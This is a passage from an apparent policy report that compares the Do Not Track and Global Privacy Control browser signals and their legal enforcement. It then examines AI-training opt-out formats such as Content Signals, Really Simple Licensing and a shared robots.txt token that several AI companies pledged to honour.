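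This system is riskier for small operators than for large ones. OpenAI can document its crawlers, publish their network addresses and call Cloudflare when something goes wrong. A researcher who writes a small crawler, or a person whose agent runs on a home computer, starts out unverified, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker acknowledge that trust may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

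## What law adds to a signal: Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Twice since 2010, browser makers have added a setting that asks websites to stop sharing a visitor's data. Each sends a single digit with every page request. Companies could ignore the first, Do Not Track (DNT), without penalty, and very few publicly agreed to follow it. California fines companies that ignore the second, Global Privacy Control (GPC).

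Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control is the closest thing the web has to an experiment on what law adds to a signal, although law isn't the only difference between them. The person opening the page also sends the signal and the website has to respect it, while in AI reading these roles are reversed.

### One digit and two documents

When a reader opens the newspaper's article about the bridge, the browser usually contacts advertising companies whose code is on the page. One of them may recognise that browser on a shoe shop's site an hour later. W3C had already tried to give people some control over this with P3P, a format in which websites described their privacy practices in detail. It approved P3P in 2002, but in *Privacy Preference Signals*, Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021) could trace only about 20,000 sites that used it.

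DNT was far simpler. Researchers at Stanford and Mozilla wrote the original proposal, and W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011, according to LWN. A browser with the setting on adds this line to its requests:

```
DNT: 1
```

`DNT: 0` means the person allows tracking, and leaving the line out means they have expressed no preference. The final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about someone's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is roughly everything one company controls. The newspaper may therefore record which of its own articles a person reads, but an advertising company that links that reading to the person's activity at the shoe shop is tracking.

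The advertising industry already had its own opt-out, but critics cited by Hils and colleagues said its definition of tracking was so narrow that it missed many techniques in use. The W3C group eventually agreed on the broader wording, but its specification doesn't define what a website must do when it receives `DNT: 1`. A site could instead name the set of compliance rules it claimed to follow, so two sites could both honour DNT and treat the same visitor differently. W3C tried to write a set of these rules in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), but four of the document's five editors left during the work, and it never became a standard. AIPREF has had similar trouble with the terms "search" and "AI use".

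### The trouble with defaults

Microsoft turned DNT on in the express setup for Internet Explorer 10 and Windows 8. The W3C text forbids this default. It requires a browser to send no DNT signal until the user chooses, unless choosing that browser implies a preference, as it might with one named "SuperDoNotTrack". On 7 September 2012 Roy Fielding of Adobe, one of the specification's two editors, changed Apache, a widely used web server program, to ignore DNT from Internet Explorer 10. Fielding's change was disabled a month later, according to PPC Land, and Microsoft reversed its default in April 2015. By then the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising trade body, had left the working group over the issue.

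Because DNT blocks nothing itself, Fielding's side had good reason to argue that it works only if recipients believe a person set it deliberately. In 2011 Mozilla reported that 17% of Firefox users in the United States had turned it on. Suppose another browser turns the signal on by default, and 10% of its users turn it off. If 17% would have turned it on themselves, the signal now comes from 90% of users, but fewer than one in five of those would have chosen it. An advertising company can then dismiss the signal as meaningless for all of them, including those who did want it.

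But the same reasoning counts against leaving the signal off by default, which also decides for people who never made a choice. If most people never open their settings, a missing signal doesn't show whether they object to tracking. The specification lets websites interpret a missing signal as they see fit, within the law, and a company that earns money from tracking will interpret it as permission.

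The loss of data probably mattered as much as the signal's meaning. An advertising company can do without tracking data on 17% of visitors, but not on 90%. Companies therefore have more reason to reject a voluntary signal as it becomes more common. AI companies could likewise dismiss the training refusals that Cloudflare generates by default.

### Many senders and nine recipients

Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and eventually Google put DNT in their browsers, but only nine companies publicly stated that they supported it, according to Hils and colleagues. The specification let a site confirm that it had respected the signal. No browser displayed the confirmation, so a company that gave up tracking data got little credit for it. Californian law required websites to disclose whether they complied with DNT, but did not require them to comply (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Websites' Global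 Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*).

W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the signal or planned to. Apple removed the setting from Safari that March. An unusual DNT value helped distinguish one browser from another, which made tracking slightly easier.

Slow procedure doesn't explain this failure. The specification had been a Candidate Recommendation, ready for companies to implement, since August 2015. Anyone who wanted to comply had three years to do so, and already had a syntax and a definition of tracking to work from.

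### Global Privacy Control borrows its meaning from law

GPC also adds one line:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed Global Privacy Control with a group of publishers, browser makers and campaigners. *Technical Report* (2025), a survey of browser privacy proposals, lists The New York Times, Mozilla, Brave and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the group, but no advertising trade body. They took the idea to a W3C Community Group in April 2020, according to Global Privacy Control's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and released an unofficial draft that October.

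They didn't have to negotiate a definition of tracking, because the California Consumer Privacy Act had taken effect that January. It gives Californians the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and a 2020 amendment extended the right to "sharing". Selling means transferring the data for money or anything else of value, while sharing means transferring it for adverts based on someone's activity elsewhere. The newspaper may still keep its own record of what a subscriber reads. The Act covers businesses that have at least $25 million in yearly revenue, sell or share data on 100,000 Californians, or earn half their revenue from selling such data.

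California also handles defaults better. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires businesses to accept any signal in a commonly used format, provided that the tool sending it makes clear to people that the signal will opt them out. A business therefore doesn't need to guess whether a particular visitor meant to opt out, and a regulator can examine the tool to check whether it made this clear. If the signal conflicts with a site setting that permits the sale of the visitor's data, the business must follow the signal, though it may tell the visitor about the conflict.

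### From Sephora to Hertz

In August 2022 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly for ignoring GPC. Companies with tracking software on Sephora's site could see which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins a shopper had put in the basket. Bonta held that the signal counts the same as clicking a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. He gave other businesses 30 days to fix similar problems, a grace period the law guaranteed until January 2023.

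Later fines have mostly been in the same range. The Disney figure comes from The Record and the Polaris figure from De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026). The Federal Express and Hertz figures come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, in *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

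| Company | Date | Sum | Other failings in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Not telling customers that it sold their data |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Not given |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Stating falsely that it did not sell or share data |
| Polaris, a vehicle maker | November 2026 | $910,986 | Making people confirm an opt-out by email |
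| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Making the opt-out harder than necessary |

Most of these cases combine several failings, so the fines aren't for ignoring the signal alone. The orders that came with the fines may matter more. Hertz must list the tracking software on its sites and test every quarter whether opt-outs work. On the same day, CalPrivacy ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied with the order.

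A single visit to a website can also produce several violations. On Polaris's site, some trackers made the visitor's browser contact other companies, and CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit.

### About half of the sites that can be checked

In February 2021, when the draft was only four months old, Hils and colleagues found GPC on fewer than ten websites. Hausladen and colleagues cite a study in which 12% of sites respected it by August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. In their own crawls of 11,708 sites, 44% respected it in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024. The samples and methods differ, but Hausladen and colleagues still regard the rise as substantial.

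Progress since then has been uneven. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian addresses in late 2025. About a fifth of those they reached used at least one of two formats that record a visitor's choice for advertisers to read. With GPC on, 47% of the sites with the older format recorded an opt-out, no better than the best earlier results. The share for the newer format was also 47%, up from 15% in April 2024. This method can't show whether GPC had any effect on the other four-fifths of sites.

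Recording an opt-out is also easier than acting on it. After Aziz and Wilson opted out, between 5% and 7% of sites, depending on the method, stopped loading tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit. Roughly a third loaded at least as many as before. Some of this loading may be lawful, because a site is allowed to keep sending data to a contractor that promises not to use it for its own business. Those contracts are private, so outsiders can't check them.

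The same caution applies to an audit by the privacy search engine webXray. *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*, published by 404 Media, reports that 55% of the sites webXray checked set advertising cookies after an opt-out. KQED reports failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. All three companies dispute or criticise the audit. Californian law doesn't restrict cookies themselves, so a cookie shows that tracking could continue but does not prove that data was sold.

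*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, concludes that GPC succeeds where DNT failed because GPC is legally enforceable. The law does explain the difference, but the survey overstates GPC's success. In the April 2024 crawl, about 1,950 sites failed to opt visitors out fully. Even if CalPrivacy kept up November's pace of three such fines a month, its fines in a year would equal less than 2% of that number. A retailer that earned $200,000 a year by ignoring GPC and risked a $1.5 million fine would do better by complying only if its yearly chance of a fine exceeded about 13%. Hausladen and colleagues sensibly advise regulators to concentrate on large publishers, which tend to use the same software on all their sites.

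### Law first, standard later

W3C's Privacy Working Group adopted GPC in November 2024, more than two years after the Sephora settlement. The *First Public Working Draft* describes GPC as a signal intended to work with laws that make its requests enforceable. The latest draft dates from 11 June 2026, according to PPC Land, and W3C's technical reviewers were just starting on it in August. GPC is therefore further from becoming a Recommendation than DNT was when W3C abandoned it.

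By November 2025, four states (California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey) required businesses to respect GPC. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten that would require GPC or a similar signal by the end of that year. Since January 2026, Californian sites have also had to confirm to visitors that they honoured the opt-out. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many do this in a confusing way.

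From January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. People will still have to choose to use it, but they will no longer have to find a browser or extension that offers it. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal consultation on rules that would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to honour it before they load software used to sell or share data. Comments are due by 20 January 2027.

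### What else could explain the difference

| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A W3C group that included browser and advertising companies | Two academics with publishers, browser makers and campaigners |
| Formal status | W3C Candidate Recommendation, then closed as a Note | Unofficial draft at the first settlement, now a W3C Working Draft |
| Request | Do not follow me across different companies' sites | Do not sell or share my data |
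| Who defines compliance | Whichever rules a website names | State law |
| Default | Off, though Microsoft turned it on | Not fixed, but the tool must make the effect clear |
| Penalty | None | Fines, and orders to change practices |

DNT had more formal status than GPC but failed, so formal status doesn't explain the outcome. The GPC draft could be finished quickly because it didn't need the advertising industry's agreement, but speed alone can't have produced compliance, since the draft itself gave companies no reason to comply. GPC's narrower request may have helped, because a website can respect GPC and still collect data for itself, though DNT also allowed most of that.

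Better software is a stronger rival explanation. By the time California began fining companies, many sites had bought consent tools, the programs behind cookie banners, which can apply an opt-out automatically. Aziz and Wilson found the most popular one, OneTrust, on 18% of the sites they reached. The sites that first received DNT signals would have had to build much of this software themselves. But websites bought consent tools largely because of privacy laws, so the better software is itself partly an effect of law.

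However, law doesn't automatically favour the signal that users want. The EU's data protection law made a visitor's consent valuable to advertising companies, so the European branch of the IAB wrote its own format for recording consent and decided which choices visitors could express. In February 2021 Hils and colleagues found the then-current version on more than 6,700 of the 100,000 most popular sites. Under that version, some companies could claim a "legitimate interest" in processing data even after a visitor clicked "Reject all".

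### Why AI companies are harder to watch and easier to count

A regulator can find Hertz's website because it is open to customers. To test whether the site honors GPC, an investigator turns on the signal, opens the site and watches which companies the browser contacts. In the Polaris case, CalPrivacy saw a Meta tracker send data when someone clicked "Decline All". But if a crawler gives no name and runs on a rented server, the regulator has nobody to fine. Even when OpenAI or Google fetches a page openly, this kind of test can't show whether the company later trains on it, so a regulator enforcing the EU's right of refusal has to examine what the company does internally.

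Compliance with GPC is similarly hard to see after data leaves the browser. Hausladen and colleagues note that regulators have no way to audit whether advertising networks stop using the data of people who opted out. Most of those networks may not know about the opt-out, since 83% of the advertisers in Aziz and Wilson's data never received it in either of the industry's formats.

AI training should be easier to police in one respect. California has to watch thousands of websites, but only a few dozen companies train large models, and most have offices and paying customers, so an inspector could visit every one. Regulators still couldn't reach anonymous scrapers, but these often collect text to sell to companies that are not anonymous. CalPrivacy's acting head of enforcement, Lara Kehoe Hoffman, says businesses can't "shift responsibility to others" when someone opts out, and must pass the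 choice along. If AI companies similarly had to check whether the publishers of text they buy had refused its use, that would put pressure on crawlers that no regulator can identify.

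## Signals that limit AI use: Content Signals, Really Simple Licensing and the shared training opt-out

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour the same opt-out from AI training, in a format that no standards body had approved. A company that honours an opt-out gives up text that a less scrupulous rival can still use. Search companies, by contrast, could agree on schema.org because labelling web content such as recipes improved their search results. In 2025, Cloudflare and a coalition of publishers had each introduced a format through which they asked much more of AI companies.

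### A name for every company

Until then, publishers had to refuse each company separately. The regional newspaper's list might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first four names belong to crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Common Crawl and Meta. The last two are policy tokens, which Google and Apple check before using pages for AI. The list goes out of date whenever a company launches or renames a crawler.

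Calvano found that by July 2025, robots.txt files on popular sites named AI bots more often than any other kind of program, and almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot. That is well below the 35.7% reported for August 2024, probably because the two counts ranked websites differently. Less popular sites were less likely to have rules for AI bots and more likely to have them for search marketing bots.

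Effort may explain part of that gap. Suppose that keeping a rule for one company up to date takes 2 units of effort a year, and that staying out of that company's training is worth 5 units to a newspaper but only 1 to the owner of a village history site. The newspaper then writes a rule for every company, and the village site's owner writes none. If one shared rule also takes 2 units of effort and four companies honour it, it is worth 4 units to the village site's owner, who now refuses as well. A company that already lets publishers refuse it by name therefore still loses some training data by agreeing to a shared rule, because more sites will opt out.

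Some publishers have put their refusals in places that crawlers don't check. The New York Times reserves its rights under EU copyright law in a comment at the top of its robots.txt file. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* points out that parsers skip comments. For photographers, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists two signals inside the image file and two informal directives, `noai` and `noimageai`, that began at the art site DeviantArt. A company that wanted to respect every refusal would have to look for all of these.

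### Three uses in one line

Cloudflare launched Content Signals in September 2025. It adds a line to robots.txt that describes what an operator may do with a page after fetching it:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The format has three categories. `search` covers building a search index and showing links with short excerpts, but not AI summaries. `ai-input` covers giving a page to a model while the model answers, which includes grounding, and `ai-train` covers training and fine-tuning. The newspaper in this example accepts search and refuses training. It leaves out `ai-input`, so it neither permits nor restricts grounding.

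Cloudflare settled in one release the definitions that AIPREF has argued over for almost two years. At launch, it said it would add the line to the robots.txt files it manages for about 3.8 million domains, allowing search and refusing training. Few formats have reached so many sites so quickly, but as with the llms.txt files that Wix generates, the number mostly reflects one company's default.

Operators didn't have to read the line. Google's parser discards lines it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A crawler that does this would find only `Allow: /` in the newspaper's file. Cloudflare tried to give the line legal weight by adding a comment that describes any restriction as a reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. A fixed format is more likely to pass the Hamburg appeal court's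 test than a sentence on a terms page, but a company could still argue that its software had no reason to look for one vendor's extension.

Wolters Kluwer calls Content Signals "a proprietary extension of robots.txt". Cloudflare has since submitted it to the IETF as an Internet-Draft, which put the text before the people working on a common vocabulary but gave it no formal standing. Authors submit more than 1,000 individual drafts a year, according to Cooper, and the IETF's AIPREF working group has adopted only its own two documents. Content Signals did, however, supply the terms for Really Simple Licensing.

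### Terms with a price attached

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher ask for payment or credit where other formats offer only yes or no. The RSL Collective published version 1.0 in December 2025. A newspaper that uses it adds one line to robots.txt with the address of a licence file:

```
License: https://courier.example/license.xml
```

The licence file is in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. The core of the newspaper's file might be:

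```
<content url="/archive/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search</permits>
    <payment type="free"/>
  </license>
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

Search engines may index the archive for free, and an AI company may fetch it for training at one cent per crawl. The newspaper could instead charge a subscription, charge a fee each time a model uses an article in an answer, or ask only for attribution. AIPREF's yes-or-no values can't express a condition like attribution.

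RSL also describes how a crawler can obtain a licence and prove to a server that it has one. Network companies that filter traffic for other companies' websites could then enforce the format by turning away crawlers without a licence. Three such companies, Fastly, Akamai and Cloudflare, backed RSL, as did Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and People Inc., a large American magazine publisher.

The Collective also offers to negotiate for its members, much as music societies collect royalties for songwriters. Wolters Kluwer says it presents itself as "a new type of collective rights management organisation" and has support mainly from American online publishers and network companies. Bargaining together makes sense, given Radsch's doubts about publishers withdrawing one at a time. But an AI company takes a threat of joint withdrawal seriously only if the Collective covers most of the content it wants.

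The Collective counted more than 1,500 supporting organisations when it released version 1.0 of RSL, but IPTC found the format in use at only 2 of the 502 news publishers it checked. Using RSL is harder than endorsing it because a publisher must set prices and publish them, possibly in conflict with a deal it is negotiating.

RSL requires more of operators than the other two signals and has received the least cooperation from them. No large AI company had publicly agreed to pay under RSL when version 1.0 came out, so publishers have little reason to adopt it first. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, which announced the shared training opt-out in October 2026, doesn't mention payment. AI companies pay for content mostly through private contracts with large publishers. Those contracts let a company choose whom to pay and keep the price secret, and a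 public price list would remove both advantages.

### Borrowing the User-agent line

The shared refusal asks for much less. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted it to the IETF as an individual Internet-Draft on 30 October and told AIPREF's mailing list the same afternoon. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes an ordinary robots.txt group in which a policy token takes the place of a crawler's name. The draft's own example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, is three lines long:

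```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site with this group refuses AI training on everything except its press kit. It states a preference in favour of training on the press kit, which is stronger than having no preference. If several paths match, the longest one applies, as it does for crawlers.

Kelley put the message on the `User-agent` line because crawlers already read that line. Illyes had suggested something similar, a `GENAI` category, at the 2024 workshop. A robots.txt parser checks whether a program with a given name may fetch a given path. An operator can give its existing parser the name `__usage_ai-training` and treat the result as the publisher's preference on training. The name is valid under RFC 9309, which permits letters, underscores and hyphens. Crawlers would need new parsing code to read a new kind of line, such as the `Content-Usage`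 line in AIPREF's attachment draft. Cooper sees compatibility with existing parsers as the main advantage of Kelley's approach, since many deployed crawlers could read the group almost immediately.

Operators must turn off one part of the lookup for the token. A parser that finds no group for a name normally falls back on the asterisk group, but Kelley's draft forbids this for the token. An operator that reused its parser without turning off the fallback would attribute preferences to publishers who had expressed none.

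The exception probably exists because nobody wrote their asterisk groups with training in mind. Suppose that in 2015 the newspaper asked all crawlers to avoid `/archive/` because its server was slow, and allowed everything else. With the fallback, that old file would count as refusing training on the archive and favouring it on the rest of the site. Without the fallback, Sasson notes, a file that lacks the new group expresses no preference. Kelley acknowledges that this was true of every robots.txt file when the draft appeared.

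### A closed site with no preference on training

The exception leads to a result that many publishers won't expect. The owner of the village history site, tired of AI companies, might write this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

A blanket `Disallow` under the asterisk stops all compliant crawlers, including those of search engines, from fetching pages from the site. But under Kelley's draft, the owner still hasn't refused training. As specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* explains, the rule "expresses no preference through this mechanism". An AI company that already has the text, perhaps from last year's crawl or from a reseller of web data, can therefore check the file, find no group for the opt-out token, and conclude that the owner has stated no objection to training.

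To refuse both, the owner adds the new group:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The token doesn't affect fetching either. If the owner later deletes the first group so that people can find the site in search engines again, GPTBot may crawl it too, and OpenAI would have to keep the pages out of training after collecting them. The table shows the four combinations for a crawler with no group of its own.

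| Groups in robots.txt | Crawler may fetch pages | Shared preference on training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | None |
| Asterisk group with `Disallow: /` | No | None |
| Token group with `Disallow: /` | Yes | Refused |
| Both | No | Refused |

The signal concerns how companies use content and doesn't block crawlers, so a publisher who wants to save bandwidth still has to block them by name or at the network. Some early news reports got this wrong. The summary of Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) describes a signal that "blocks scraping for AI training". TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains the signal correctly, but its headline credits OpenAI with a draft written at Anthropic.

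The newspaper wants search visitors, so it would keep its site open and might invite training on its bridge coverage:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/bridge/drafts/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /archive/bridge/
```

This file's rules contradict each other for `/archive/bridge/drafts/schedule.html`, where the longest match in the token group is the `Allow` line. Taken literally, they mean that the newspaper asks crawlers not to fetch its drafts but is in favour of training on any copy that turns up. AIPREF's attachment draft avoids the contradiction by applying preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. To avoid it under Kelley's scheme, the newspaper would have to repeat the `Disallow` line in the second group, even though one of the five goals Rijo lists for Kelley's draft is that publishers shouldn't have to restate existing rules. Kelley's version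 is still shorter for most sites, because it needs only one token group for the whole file, while under AIPREF's draft a newspaper with a separate Googlebot group would have to copy its `Content-Usage` lines there.

### Four pledges

OpenAI said it supported the token because website operators had been maintaining "separate rules for each and every provider", and Google and Microsoft gave nearly identical reasons. Two days later, *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) noted that the companies differ on almost everything else. The table draws on Rijo, Sasson and OpenAI's post.

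| Company | Start | What a shared refusal covers | Effect on grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | AI training, as in Kelley's draft | None announced |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of future Gemini models | Also refuses grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | None, with a separate setting for each page |
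| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | None announced |

Cooper believes all four have committed to support the token by 2027, but only Microsoft has given a specific date. Search Engine World reported that Anthropic began to recognise the signal on 30 October. Kelley was more cautious on the mailing list, writing that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft" but expecting support across its services to take time.

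Google will treat a site that uses the shared training opt-out as if it had disallowed Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding. A publisher that opts out of training will therefore also disappear from Gemini answers that draw on web pages, even if it wants to appear in them. The opt-out does not affect ordinary search results or AI Overviews.

A publisher can override this by naming Google-Extended, because, as specification.website notes, Google applies the shared refusal only where the file doesn't mention that token. Sasson accordingly suggests that sites which value Gemini's answers explicitly allow Google-Extended. That works, but it is worse advice than it sounds, because the same line allows Google to train on the site. An old rule can also defeat a new refusal:

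```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A newspaper that wrote the first group in 2024 and added the second in 2027 would probably think it had refused training everywhere, but Google would follow the older group and the events pages would stay available to Gemini.

**Microsoft** offers separate controls for training and grounding. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, quotes Krishna Madhavan, a product manager at Bing, who promises that sites can opt out of "training, grounding, or both" and remain eligible for Bing's search results. Grounding is allowed by default, but publishers can refuse it for individual pages. A middle setting, `DisallowExtended`, lets Microsoft use a page in its own products, such as Copilot, but not in the grounding service it sells to other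 businesses. A tag or header on a single page can also override the site's shared training preference. This is the most detailed of the four offers and the most useful for publishers who care about summaries.

It also carries the greatest risk of an accident. Until now, publishers have limited Microsoft's AI use with NoArchive and NoCache, tags originally meant to stop search engines from showing stored copies of pages. Microsoft will stop treating them as AI controls on 1 March 2027, or sooner on any site where it detects one of the new preferences. If the newspaper has NoArchive on 5,000 articles and an editor tries the new grounding setting on one events page in February, Microsoft would ignore the old tags on all 5,000, which would become available for grounding by default. The shared token is one of the new preferences, so adding it to robots.txt might have the same effect. A temporary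 grounding setting opens in Bing's tool for website owners on 15 December 2026, but only for sites still using the old tags that day.

**OpenAI** has left the most questions unanswered. Its phrase "foundational generative AI training" could be narrower than AIPREF's definition. If "foundational" means only the initial training of a large model, a publisher's refusal might not cover later fine-tuning. OpenAI has promised details when it implements the signal. It says its existing crawler controls will still apply, but doesn't explain what happens if a site allows GPTBot and refuses the shared token. Google gives its own token precedence in such a conflict, whereas the refusal would prevail under Keller and Thomson's combination rule. Until OpenAI chooses, publishers can avoid the conflict by keeping the two rules consistent, as Sasson advises.

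These differences defeat part of the token's purpose. A single spelling will save publishers from keeping a list of names for the four companies, but they still won't be able to predict what a refusal does at each one. Keller's warning about formats that share words but not meanings concerned rival vocabularies, but it also applies within this one.

### Meta's terms

Meta did not join the pledge. According to Technical SEO News, where Sasson writes, new commercial terms took effect the same day and allow Meta to crawl the website of any business that uses its products and train AI on the contents. The publication recommends blocking Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's AI crawler, but still allowing Meta-WebIndexer.

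A newspaper that uses Meta's business products to promote its bridge coverage on Facebook could therefore refuse AI training in robots.txt while granting it to Meta by contract. A specific agreement would normally outweigh a general preference, and Keller and Thomson's approach to licences supports the same conclusion. Meta would therefore have a reasonable argument even if it supported the token. Publishers have rarely managed to bind crawlers by contract, but Meta's position is stronger because its business customers accepted its terms.

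### Early reactions

Commentators who write for publishers were lukewarm about the token. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses that publishers still depend on companies to honour it and describes the differing timelines as an unenforced patchwork. Sasson recommends writing the group now, calling three companies' promises to read it "reason enough". Because of the Microsoft tags, publishers should check for NoArchive first.

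Cooper welcomes the end of the ever-growing list of crawler names but thinks the companies chose the easier problem. The industry has shifted its attention from training to inference, when a finished model answers questions, and the token doesn't address inference. It also doesn't let a publisher write "search: yes; AI training: no" in one place, although Google and Microsoft could have borrowed AIPREF's nearly settled definition of search, just as Kelley borrowed its definition of training.

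The lack of a shared search preference matters less in practice than it may seem, because Google and Microsoft keep publishers in search results even if they refuse training through the token. It still matters for the future, because publishers' place in search currently depends on the two companies' policies. A shared preference would have committed both companies to a public definition of search that excludes AI summaries.

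### What AIPREF has done with the draft

Cooper reports that the IETF's AIPREF group had not yet considered Kelley's draft by 4 November. The IETF's archive lists an AIPREF virtual meeting scheduled for 21 October, but that was nine days before the draft appeared. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) was therefore premature in describing the controls as "under consideration by the IETF". AIPREF can adopt the draft, merge the idea into its own attachment draft, or leave it alone. The IETF's page for Kelley's draft lists a single version, classed as an individual document with "no formal standing".

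The draft will expire on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley renews it or AIPREF takes it over. Microsoft should have been honouring the token for three months by then, and publishers may have already put it in their files. If AIPREF still prefers its own `Content-Usage` line at that point, it would have to choose between standardising Kelley's token and asking everyone to change. Cooper thinks the token may become the de facto standard "regardless of where the standards end up".

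Its meaning is less settled, because Kelley's draft takes the definition of AI training from a vocabulary that AIPREF is still revising. If the group widens the definition to cover models in general, as people at the Toronto meeting preferred, the four companies will have to decide whether they promised to honour the September 2026 wording or AIPREF's final version.

### Who brought about the agreement

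Supporters of informal specifications can fairly call the token a success. One engineer wrote a ten-page draft, reused a format publishers already knew, and needed nobody's approval. Four competitors promised support the day the draft appeared, 21 months after the IETF chartered AIPREF.

But the four companies made their announcements simultaneously, so they must have agreed before most publishers could read the text. In this respect the token is more like schema.org in its first year than Koster's robots.txt. An individual without access to those companies could have published the same three lines without getting them adopted. Even Cloudflare's distribution to publishers wasn't enough for Content Signals.

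AIPREF has not finished any of its work, but it still helped shape the token. The token uses AIPREF's definition of training, and people from three of the four companies had been active in the group, so they knew which wording their competitors could accept. However, AIPREF never decided to support the token, and its procedures, including appeals and the duty to answer objections, played no part in the outcome.

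The evidence for regulatory pressure is circumstantial. All four companies have signed the EU's code of practice, according to ScrapingBee. AIPREF grew partly out of the drafting of that code, and Keller reports that people involved widely expected the code to refer to the IETF's work. Google mentioned its talks with the UK's CMA when it announced its Search controls. Meta, which did not join the pledge, had refused to sign the code in July 2025. A company facing this pressure benefits from having a working format to show officials before the European Commission publishes its own list.

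That pattern is suggestive, but only four of the 23 signatories ScrapingBee counts made the October pledge, so signing the code evidently wasn't enough to bring a company into it. No regulator had ordered a shared training refusal. The CMA had considered a separate choice for training outside Search but declined to require one. Law probably made the companies more willing to agree, but it doesn't explain why they chose this particular signal.

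The companies' own interests explain the pledge's contents better. Each company already let publishers refuse training by name, so the shared token adds only the refusals of sites that found the old method too much work. Acting together also meant that none of the four fell behind the others. If OpenAI alone had made refusing easier, it would have lost text that Google and Anthropic could still use. The same reasoning predicts that the companies would avoid a shared signal on grounding, which would remove fresh articles from products people use every day, and would not commit to paying. Both predictions have held so far.

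Microsoft's grounding control does not fit this account well. Microsoft let publishers refuse grounding for individual pages without a regulator's order, whereas Google offered nothing comparable in Search until the CMA ordered it to. Microsoft is a much smaller search company than Google, so it may have more to gain from publishers' goodwill and less to lose if some of them refuse. It also made permission the default and retired an older control when it introduced the new one. Still, the control is evidence that a company will sometimes restrict its own use of content for commercial reasons, even when that use is valuable. Google's version of the pledge is evidence to the contrary, because a newspaper that refuses training there must also give up its place in Gemini's answers.

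## Who standardises agent identity and agent protocols

Someone who thinks text files like robots.txt can do without a standards body may still want one for protocols, the exact sequences of messages that programs exchange. A crawler that misreads a line in robots.txt fetches a page it should have skipped, and everything else keeps working. But a signature check fails if the sender's and the website's versions of the signed text differ by one character. Attackers also have a reason to look for mistakes in these checks, because a scraper that can pass for Google gets into sites that would otherwise block it.

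The companies building agents have not waited for a standard. Cloudflare was accepting signed requests 14 months before an IETF working group adopted a draft on how to write them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted Anthropic's protocol for connecting agents to other software within about six months of its release, without any standards body's approval.

### A name anyone can type

When the haulage firm's agent opens the newspaper's article about the bridge, the newspaper can't use the User-Agent header to verify who sent the request, because the sender writes the header. The header can also affect how pages display, so an agent running on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may use Chromium's name to make them display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

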